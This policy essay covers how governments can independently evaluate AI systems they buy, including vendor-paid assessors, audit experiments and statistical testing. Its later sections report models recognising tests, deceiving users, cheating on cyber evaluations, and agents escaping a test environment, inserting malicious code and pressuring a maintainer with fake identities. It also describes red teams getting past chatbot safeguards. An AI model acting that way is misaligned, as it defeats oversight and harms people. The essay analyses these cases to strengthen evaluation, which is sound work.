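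Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a system for a high-risk use such as benefits, policing or recruitment normally checks it against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies, without needing an outside assessment. Some biometric systems, which identify people from features such as their faces, need an assessment by an independent organisation unless the developer has followed recognised standards. A city that builds a model for its own use, as Amsterdam did, would count as the developer and would assess its own model.

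A public body that buys a high-risk system must normally assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it and notify the national authority of the results. This assessment resembles the American impact assessment but has no internal reviewer. The national authority has stronger powers than anyone under the US memoranda, because it can demand documents and data and, if these are not enough, the source code. However, it would normally use these powers to investigate a system on the market rather than to approve each purchase beforehand.

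The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses by public bodies. Systems that public authorities already had in use have until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design first. An authority that buys a fraud model in the meantime will have to write its own testing requirements into the contract.

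## Can an assessor paid by the seller be independent?

An assessor paid by the seller can judge a product honestly, but has a financial reason to leave problems out of its report. The US government already relies on such assessors to check the security of the cloud services it buys, and it is now encouraging agencies to adopt AI tools that run in the cloud. The best evidence on whether this incentive affects what assessors report comes from India, where the same pollution audit firms reported more violations when the polluters neither chose nor paid them.

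### How a vendor gets a cloud service approved

The Obama administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. GSA runs it. The investigative newsroom ProPublica describes the route that many services have taken:

1. The vendor hires and pays an assessor from among the firms that FedRAMP has approved.
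2. The assessor tests the service against federal security standards. These require, for example, that the vendor encrypt data as it travels between servers.
3. An agency that wants the service reviews it against the same standards and decides whether to use it.
4. FedRAMP reviews the whole package and decides whether to authorise the service for other agencies.

Agencies can use the service while FedRAMP is still reviewing it. The seller may hire the same assessor again every year. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had used one firm, Kratos, for its initial FedRAMP and Defense Department approvals and for the annual assessments afterwards. An assessor that writes a harsh first report therefore risks losing years of work.

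The assessor checks only security. An AI service could pass and still give wrong answers.

### What the assessors said privately

Microsoft hired two firms, first Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High, its set of cloud services for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos still recommended the product in its official assessment.

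FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in their reports. This was useful, but it was also an admission that the official reports could omit such criticism. An agency that read only the official report would not have learned of it.

FedRAMP's own staff had the same trouble. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data, starting with just email. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department, which had been using GCC High since 2020. The department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft.

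A new FedRAMP team tried again in 2024. It managed to review only two of the many services in GCC High and found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. FedRAMP authorised the product anyway that December, largely because agencies were already using it, and attached a warning about unknown risks.

The conflict of interest explains only part of this. FedRAMP's reviewers, whom Microsoft did not pay, recorded a critical conclusion, but by then rejecting GCC High would have disrupted several agencies. A more candid report from the assessor in 2020 could have reached the Justice Department before the product spread.

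### How the programme and the companies replied

Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings and blamed the dispute on the lack of a standard for the diagrams. The claim about the warnings comes from an unnamed former reviewer, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

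GSA said the arrangement creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. It also said that assessors should state problems formally so that the vendor can fix them. Assessors ought to do this, but FedRAMP needed a confidential channel because not all of them do.

FedRAMP has some power over assessors. It put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its staff more training.

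GSA says FedRAMP has made "significant reforms to strengthen governance" since 2020. However, the government's own check has also weakened. Under a 2024 White House memorandum, FedRAMP was meant to validate vendors' security claims, but GSA now says FedRAMP's role is to ensure that agencies have enough information to judge for themselves. After staff and budget cuts, FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and $10 million a year, but is issuing a record number of authorisations. Vendors were still paying their assessors in April 2026, when Dudley warned of the same conflict of interest in AI purchases in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026).

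### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required independent pollution audits of certain factories since 1996. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

The old rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

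The sample was 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
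- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at factories under the old rules, which the auditors of those factories did not expect. For particulates, a form of air pollution, those auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59 percent above it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of their readings as just below the limit, when few actually were. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

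The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them, so it is unlikely that the new rules merely attracted more honest firms.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), although a few extremely dirty factories account for part of this. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above it.

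The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers argued that the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. 3ie, which helped fund the study, credits it with improving Gujarat's audits.

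### What carries over to AI

The same financial incentives should apply to AI evaluation. A vendor that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and an evaluator on a low fee has a reason to run fewer tests. The result also suggests that choosing an honest firm isn't enough, since the same firms behaved differently under different rules.

The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI systems. A pollution reading has a known correct value, or close to it, because a second team can measure the same chemical at the same outlet and compare it with a legal limit. Two competent teams evaluating an AI model may ask it different questions, set it up differently and disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer, so their results can differ even if both teams are honest.

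An accuracy bonus could even do harm. With no agreed right answer, it would reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checked their work, and a team that found a fault nobody else had looked for could lose money.

A second team could still repeat part of an evaluation by running the same questions on the same version of the model, with the same settings, and counting how many results match. This would expose an evaluator that had invented its results or left out the bad ones. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access. Repeating a test will not reveal what the first evaluator failed to test, but planting known faults could.

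Gujarat's factories also had reason to care what the auditors reported, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. A US agency can often accept the risk and use an AI system despite a bad report, so honest reports may have less effect there.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models and accepts donations. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require METR to remove information from them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

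Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything from this assessment that was not already public, a much broader right than the one it had just announced. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on redacted evidence.

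The access was still useful. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read, and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

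METR (2026) had also published a review in May finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish such a finding.

Critics still doubt METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's later promise not to veto reports answers some of this criticism, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

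Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is closer to FedRAMP's. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to red-team models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps governments deploy AI, so a report that discouraged adoption could hurt that business. Anthropic has acknowledged that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but says neither source exists yet.

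More companies may soon have outside auditors. Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. If the companies hire the auditors themselves, as vendors do under FedRAMP, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as FedRAMP assessors.

Even a thorough assessment of a developer would not replace an agency's own tests. METR might establish that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the agency would still need to know whether the model makes fair decisions about benefits.

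### What the remedies would cost

There are several ways to weaken the link between an assessor and the seller, and some would work better together.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the buyer | The seller cannot shop for a lenient assessor | The buyer may want the product too, and the assessor may not know it well |
| Pooled fees | The assessor's income no longer depends on pleasing one client | Somebody has to set the fees and collect the money |
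| Rotation | No assessor stays with a client for long | Each new assessor has to learn the system again |
| Liability | Lying becomes more expensive | Assessors charge more and write more guarded reports |
| Public evaluators | The seller's money plays no part | Taxpayers fund the staff, and a government can cut them |

Rotating assessors is the weakest remedy on its own. Gujarat already rotated auditors under its old rules, but false reports were common because the next auditor also wanted to be hired. Kratos replaced Coalfire as the assessor for GCC High and, according to the former reviewer, ran into the same obstacle.

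Liability is more useful against a vendor that lies to its assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, accusing her of hiding a cloud product's faults from assessors and telling others to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. The department did not charge Accenture, which said it had reported the matter itself. Liability is much harder to use against an assessor who simply asked too few questions. With AI, a court would also struggle to tell a careless test from a reasonable one that missed something.

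The best evidence supports assigning assessors to vendors and pooling the fees. FedRAMP already approves assessors, so it could also choose one for each vendor and collect the fee. FedRAMP would be better suited to this than the purchasing agency, because an agency that has already adopted a product has a reason to defend it, as the Justice Department did with GCC High. The S.i. Systems review of Phoenix showed that buyers can also influence assessors.

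But good audits would probably cost more. Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment does not show that sellers would accept a levy. A flat fee would also work poorly for AI, because a model that decides benefit claims needs far more testing than one that drafts emails. Central government funding, which NASA uses for most of its reviews, avoids the need for a levy but has to compete with other spending.

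Public evaluators have the same budget problem, as the cuts at FedRAMP and the Pentagon's test office show. They can also come under pressure from agencies that want a product approved.

All of these remedies need qualified people. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, but AI evaluation is so new that few people are qualified to do it, and choosing among them at random would change little. Many of the people who understand advanced models have worked at the companies that build them or have friends there, so a strict rule on conflicts of interest would leave even fewer evaluators.

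Until there are more evaluators, a small public team could repeat a random fifth of the tests that vendor-paid assessors report, as the colleges did in Gujarat. This would take far fewer people than testing every product from scratch, but it would only be a stopgap because vendors could still choose the assessors who ask the easiest questions.

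## What must an evaluator see and test to find an unsafe AI system?

Even an independent evaluator can pass an unsafe system if the tests are too easy. To find the faults, the evaluator needs realistic cases that the vendor has not seen and a working copy of the whole system, tested with the staff who will use it, and must test again whenever something changes. For many government uses, such as sorting benefit claims, black-box access and enough cases will expose the worst faults. They will not reliably expose a vendor that substitutes answers or a model that behaves well only during tests. The evaluator needs to see inside the model to look for those problems, and the methods for doing so are still weak.

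### Why a specification is not enough

The specification for an ordinary program sets out rules, and an evaluator can check the code against each one. Nobody writes the rules for a model that learns from data. The developer of a fraud detector, for example, gives it thousands of past claims labelled honest or fraudulent, and training adjusts its weights until its scores mostly match the labels. The specification may require the detector to respond within two seconds, keep a log and find fraud. An evaluator can verify the speed and the log in an afternoon, but can test whether the detector finds fraud only by running it on cases whose correct answers are known.

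ISO/IEC's draft on verification and validation notes that slight changes in a learned model's input can change its output, and that in a changing environment a tester may not know the correct result beforehand. Among other techniques, it recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a certain property. Such a proof might establish that small changes to a claim never flip the detector's answer, but it would not show that the answer is correct.

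### Deciding what counts as a harmful failure

If a benefits agency wants to buy a fraud detector, the evaluator should start by listing the failures that would hurt somebody. The detector might flag honest people, miss fraud, treat some groups worse than others or reveal private data. Each failure needs its own measure and maximum rate, and the agency should set both before it sees any results, as Amsterdam did for Smart Check.

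The limits should differ because some errors do more harm than others. An unnecessary request for documents takes up a claimant's afternoon, while a wrongly stopped payment can leave the claimant unable to pay rent. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, a program that clears every claim is 98 percent accurate but detects no fraud.

### Describing the conditions of real use

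The evaluator next describes who will use the system, on what inputs and with which settings. The fraud detector's inputs include badly scanned forms, claims with missing wage records, claims from seasonal workers with irregular pay and some claims from people trying to cheat. The best test cases are a random sample of the agency's recent claims. Experts should decide the right answer for each claim without seeing the detector's score. Past decisions are a poor answer key because a model trained on them may have learned the staff's mistakes. The evaluator should add extra cases for rare but serious kinds of claim and report those results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

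Few agencies have staff who can design all this, but some help may be coming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, agreed in March 2026 to help GSA develop methods for testing models on the USAi platform. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the work covers performance and security "within real-world user workflows", before and after deployment. Good shared methods would save each agency from inventing its own, but someone in the agency would still have to supply the cases and run the tests.

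### Keeping the cases from the vendor

A model can score well on a test because its training data included the questions. This can happen without cheating, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many standard tests are available. Buyers can therefore reasonably use public test scores to shortlist products, but a high score is a weak reason to accept one.

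*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that grades models on data NIST does not release in advance. An agency can do something similar fairly cheaply by testing models on its own claim files, which are not on the web. It can also write fresh versions of published questions and compare the scores. If a model does much better on the published versions, it has probably memorised some of them. On a hosted service, the vendor sees the questions, so the evaluator should replace some of them before every new round.

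### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the evaluator runs *n* cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent and representative of real use, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Any failure rate above the bound would have had a more than 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

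| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| about 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an evaluator needs to run 2,995 cases without a failure. A small demonstration is weak evidence, because a system that fails once in 1,000 cases will pass a 100-case test without a failure about 90 percent of the time.

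Good systems can also fail this test. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 cases. An evaluator who wants to allow one failure needs about 4,740 cases to support the same claim. The evaluator should set the number of cases and permitted failures in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

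Running 2,995 cases through a computer may take only minutes, but judging the answers can take much longer. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, one person would need about 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

### What an accurate detector does to honest people

Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. The detector catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and clears 95 percent of the honest ones.

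| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged claims, or 27 percent, are fraudulent. The share is this low because the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claims, and honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1.

A vendor could run the same detector on a test set with equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims and truthfully report that 95 percent of its flags were correct. At a 2 percent fraud rate, the agency's detector would have to clear about 98.2 percent of honest claims for half of its flags to be correct. The evaluator therefore has to ask what mix of cases produced any such figure. Amsterdam's unrepresentative training data probably caused a version of this problem.

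Whether 27 percent is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It may be acceptable if an official briefly checks a wage record and closes the file. If a flag leads straight to a demand for money, as it did under MiDAS, the agency would wrongly accuse 4,900 people.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Both calculations assume that the test resembles real use, and the 3/*n* rule also assumes that the cases are independent. The most common difficulty is that a random sample contains few rare inputs. If seasonal workers file 1 percent of claims, a random sample of 3,000 claims will include about 30 of theirs. Thirty results without a failure show only that the failure rate for seasonal workers is probably below 10 percent, even though the overall bound is 1 in 1,000.

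Failures can also be correlated. An evaluator who makes 3,000 cases by rewording 30 originals may have little more evidence than the 30 provide. Repeating a question is worthwhile because language models can answer it differently each time, but this measures consistency and doesn't cover new situations. Correlation also makes the harm worse once a system is in use, because a model that misunderstands seasonal pay affects every seasonal worker in the programme, while a clerk who misunderstands it affects only that clerk's own cases.

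Failure rates estimated from random inputs do not apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. An attacker who finds an input that ordinary users would type once in a million conversations can use it reliably. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute that used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave dangerous instructions it had refused at first. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

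For attacks, a better measure is how much time, skill and money a capable team needs to succeed. The result then depends on the evaluator's budget. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a two-day exercise finds nothing, it shows only that the team could not succeed in two days.

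### Testing the staff along with the software

The detector only flags claims, and people decide what to do next. In the example, 6,700 flags at two hours each would take 13,400 hours, or about a year's work for eight full-time investigators. If the agency has four, they will have to rush or let the cases pile up, as happened at the Phoenix pay centre. Even with enough investigators, if they wrongly confirm only one in ten of the flags on honest claims, 490 honest people will be accused.

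The evaluator should therefore measure the final decisions as well as the detector's scores. The evaluator can give comparable claims to two groups of ordinary staff, one with the detector and one without, and compare their errors and speed. The evaluator can also secretly include claims that the detector has scored wrongly and count how often staff notice. Staff who nearly always accept the wrong scores add very little protection. This is a form of operational testing, which the Pentagon's manuals already require for AI-enabled weapons overseen by its test office.

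Guidance on such experiments is still new. That November, NIST asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the difference that AI makes to what people can do. Researchers mostly use the term for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to attack a computer network, but comparing people with and without an AI tool would work just as well for a benefits office.

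### Retesting after changes

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so the evaluator should record the model's version, the system prompt, the settings, the connected tools, any documents the system uses, and the version of the test. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether the system in use is the one that passed.

An agency that runs its own copy of a model can retest before each upgrade. The vendor of a hosted service may consider a change too small to mention, even if the contract requires notice. The agency can watch for unannounced updates by testing the system every night on, say, 200 cases drawn at random from a large private pool. If the system normally gets 95 percent right, it will average about ten errors a night. Twelve or thirteen is within normal variation, but chance alone would produce 20 or more only about once a year, so that many errors is a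 good reason to call the vendor and rerun the full test.

The system can also become unsafe while the model stays the same. A change in the law may change the right answers, new users may ask different questions, and fraudsters may learn what the detector misses. In the example, if the fraud rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, the share of flags that are correct drops from 27 percent to about 15 percent. The agency should decide in advance which events require a full retest, including events outside the vendor's control.

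### What each level of access can reveal

Writers use the same names for different levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of a model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to different words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for deployment records, such as logs, prompts and the actions an agent took, without any view of the internals. An agency may already hold many of those records for a system it runs. A contract should therefore list the items the evaluator will get instead of promising "grey-box access".

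| Access | Faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Wrong answers, unequal treatment, weak safeguards | Substituted answers, and faults that appear only on inputs nobody tries |
| Written reasoning | Dangerous plans, or a refusal that looks like inability | Anything the model does not write down |
| Deployment logs | Forbidden actions, wrong settings, unannounced changes | Causes inside the model |
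| Weights and internal activity | Signs of lying, manipulation or hidden aims | Kinds of deception the detection method has not met before |
| Training records | Biased labels, missing groups, leaked test questions | How staff will use the system |
| Engineers | Known problems, recent changes, undocumented settings | Problems the engineers have not found or will not discuss |

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that the value of deeper access to a model depends on the fault the auditor is looking for. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many queries it could make.

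In an experiment on unequal treatment, auditors estimated the gap between average predictions for two groups in each of 1,650 small models built for the study. Once the auditors were large enough, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. For an agency, it means that a vendor's refusal to give access to its model's internals is not a good reason to skip testing the model for bias.

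In the manipulation case, the developer instead answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored each auditor on how well it separated manipulated responses from honest ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Auditors who saw only the final predictions scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they made. Those who could also see the model's raw score and all its internal layers averaged roughly 0.7, which is still unreliable. An agency that lets the vendor run its test data, as M-25-21 allows, may be unable to detect this kind of substitution from the answers alone.

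The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, which the experimenters had told to deceive the user in some conversations. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, while deeper layers added almost nothing. An auditor with that one layer and 100 conversations scored 0.92, slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no internal access. When the researchers tested the trained auditors on new kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie, the auditors for two of the models did no better than guessing. An evaluator could therefore trust such a detector and still miss lies unlike those it was trained on.

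The fairness and manipulation experiments used toy models with five input features, so their exact figures will not carry over to commercial products. But some evidence comes from larger systems. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found an objective that its developers had hidden, while a team with only ordinary query access did not.

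Charnock and colleagues propose matching an evaluator's access to the risk, from black-box access and minimal information for minor updates and low-risk models to full internal access for large jumps in capability or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Their proposal addresses dangerous abilities such as helping to build weapons. For a fraud detector, a sensible minimum would be the live system, complete logs, a description of the training data and an engineer who has to answer questions. Access to the model's weights matters more for an agent that can act without approval.

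An agency can also get deeper access by choosing a product whose model weights are published. Some companies publish them, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out, which lets customers evaluate the models without asking permission. But published weights don't necessarily come with the training records, and the agency still needs somebody who knows how to examine the weights.

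### Why vendors limit access

Vendors have real reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, which are trade secrets. Detailed knowledge of the safety filters would help attackers get around them, and leaked weights would let a rival or a foreign government run the model. Training data can contain personal information. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes up engineers' time and can delay a release.

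Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues also suggest interfaces that let an evaluator run certain analyses on a model but not copy it. These measures address most of the objections to a short list of approved evaluators. They would be much less practical if hundreds of agencies each wanted to inspect the same model, which is a good reason to do the deepest checks once and share the results.

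None of these reasons justifies refusing black-box tests of a product the vendor is already selling to the agency. Yet outsiders are not guaranteed even this access. Developers decide who gets to examine their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

Lack of time also limits evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week leaves little time to investigate a strange result, and other evaluators have had more than 20 working days.

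Companies have sometimes given evaluators more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI also writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that outside teams apply their own methods in open-ended testing. But such access depends on the company's consent, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access to model internals, source code and training data was still very limited.

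OpenAI was less open after its agents escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not already public. They also could not query the main model involved, and without that, access to a company's offices is not much use to an evaluator.

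### Models that can recognise a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves the same way once deployed. Many language models can now tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of conversations and asked which came from evaluations. All 12 scored well above chance, and among each company's closed models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

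A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then restored its ordinary behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Another found that when reasoning models wrote that they were in a test, this had little effect on what they did. However, one outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's safety because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That was the right decision, since a clean result would have been hard to interpret.

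The problem could distort a result in either direction. A model might behave better than usual, hide an ability, or take reckless actions because nothing in a simulation seems to matter. This problem is much less of a worry for a simple fraud detector, which scores a claim from a few numbers and has no information about why it is being run.

Government agencies have an advantage in testing because they can use their real work as test material. An evaluator can take recent cases, remove the personal details and send them through the same accounts, at the same pace and in the same format as ordinary requests. This makes it harder for a vendor to give the evaluator a better version than everyone else gets. For a system with serious consequences, the evaluator can then compare the test results with a sample of outputs from the first weeks of use. If performance drops sharply, the test was not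 a good guide to real use, whatever the reason.

### Agents with live tools

An agent can do harm while working towards a good answer. An evaluator who reads only the final answer will miss a deleted file or an email sent to the wrong person. The test has to list the actions the agent is allowed to take, and the evaluator has to check every action in the log against that list.

Reading the log also protects against inflated scores. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. An agent that reaches the target by exploiting a flaw in the test has not shown that it can do the job, and it may look for similar shortcuts in an agency's systems.

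The test itself can be dangerous. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents that the institute was evaluating took action against real people and organisations on the internet. They did so 19 times across 122 attempts at two test exercises, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

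The institute tested both models with safety filters off and in a configuration that was not on sale, so the incident does not show how often a commercial agent would do this, but it does show that expert evaluators can lose control of a test. An agency with less experience should first give an agent copies of its tools, such as a payment system that moves no money and an email system that delivers nothing. The agency can then connect the real tools one at a time, starting with those whose effects it can reverse.

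### The American and British evaluation bodies

Few agencies can examine a model's internals or spend weeks attacking it, so most may have to rely on public-sector specialists. In the US, NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The center tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

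By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could test what a model can do rather than what it normally refuses to do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An ordinary agency could not expect to negotiate access this good.

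The centre is short of money. IFP, a think tank that wants it to grow, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million for fiscal 2026, including part of a temporary loan. The president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

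The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, nearly six times as much as the American centre, and more than 100 technical staff. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, and the New York Times reported that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. It publishes free software for running evaluations, and an agency could use this software with its own test cases.

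Accounts of the institute's access differ. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the newspaper reported that the institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies share their general methods but not the details. The institute has no regulatory power and keeps much of its research private.

Neither body routinely tests a finished product for the agency that wants to buy it. An agency could reasonably use the two bodies' findings to decide which models to consider, then run its own tests on the complete system.

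That works only if the findings reach the agency. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its results on advanced models. The president had just ordered a separate, classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for setting it up, and that CISA has lost a third of its staff. When the administration settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests in August, a White House official did not immediately explain how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A contracting officer choosing between two models might therefore not know that another part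 of the government had already found one of them unsafe.

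## Should evaluators be able to stop a purchase?

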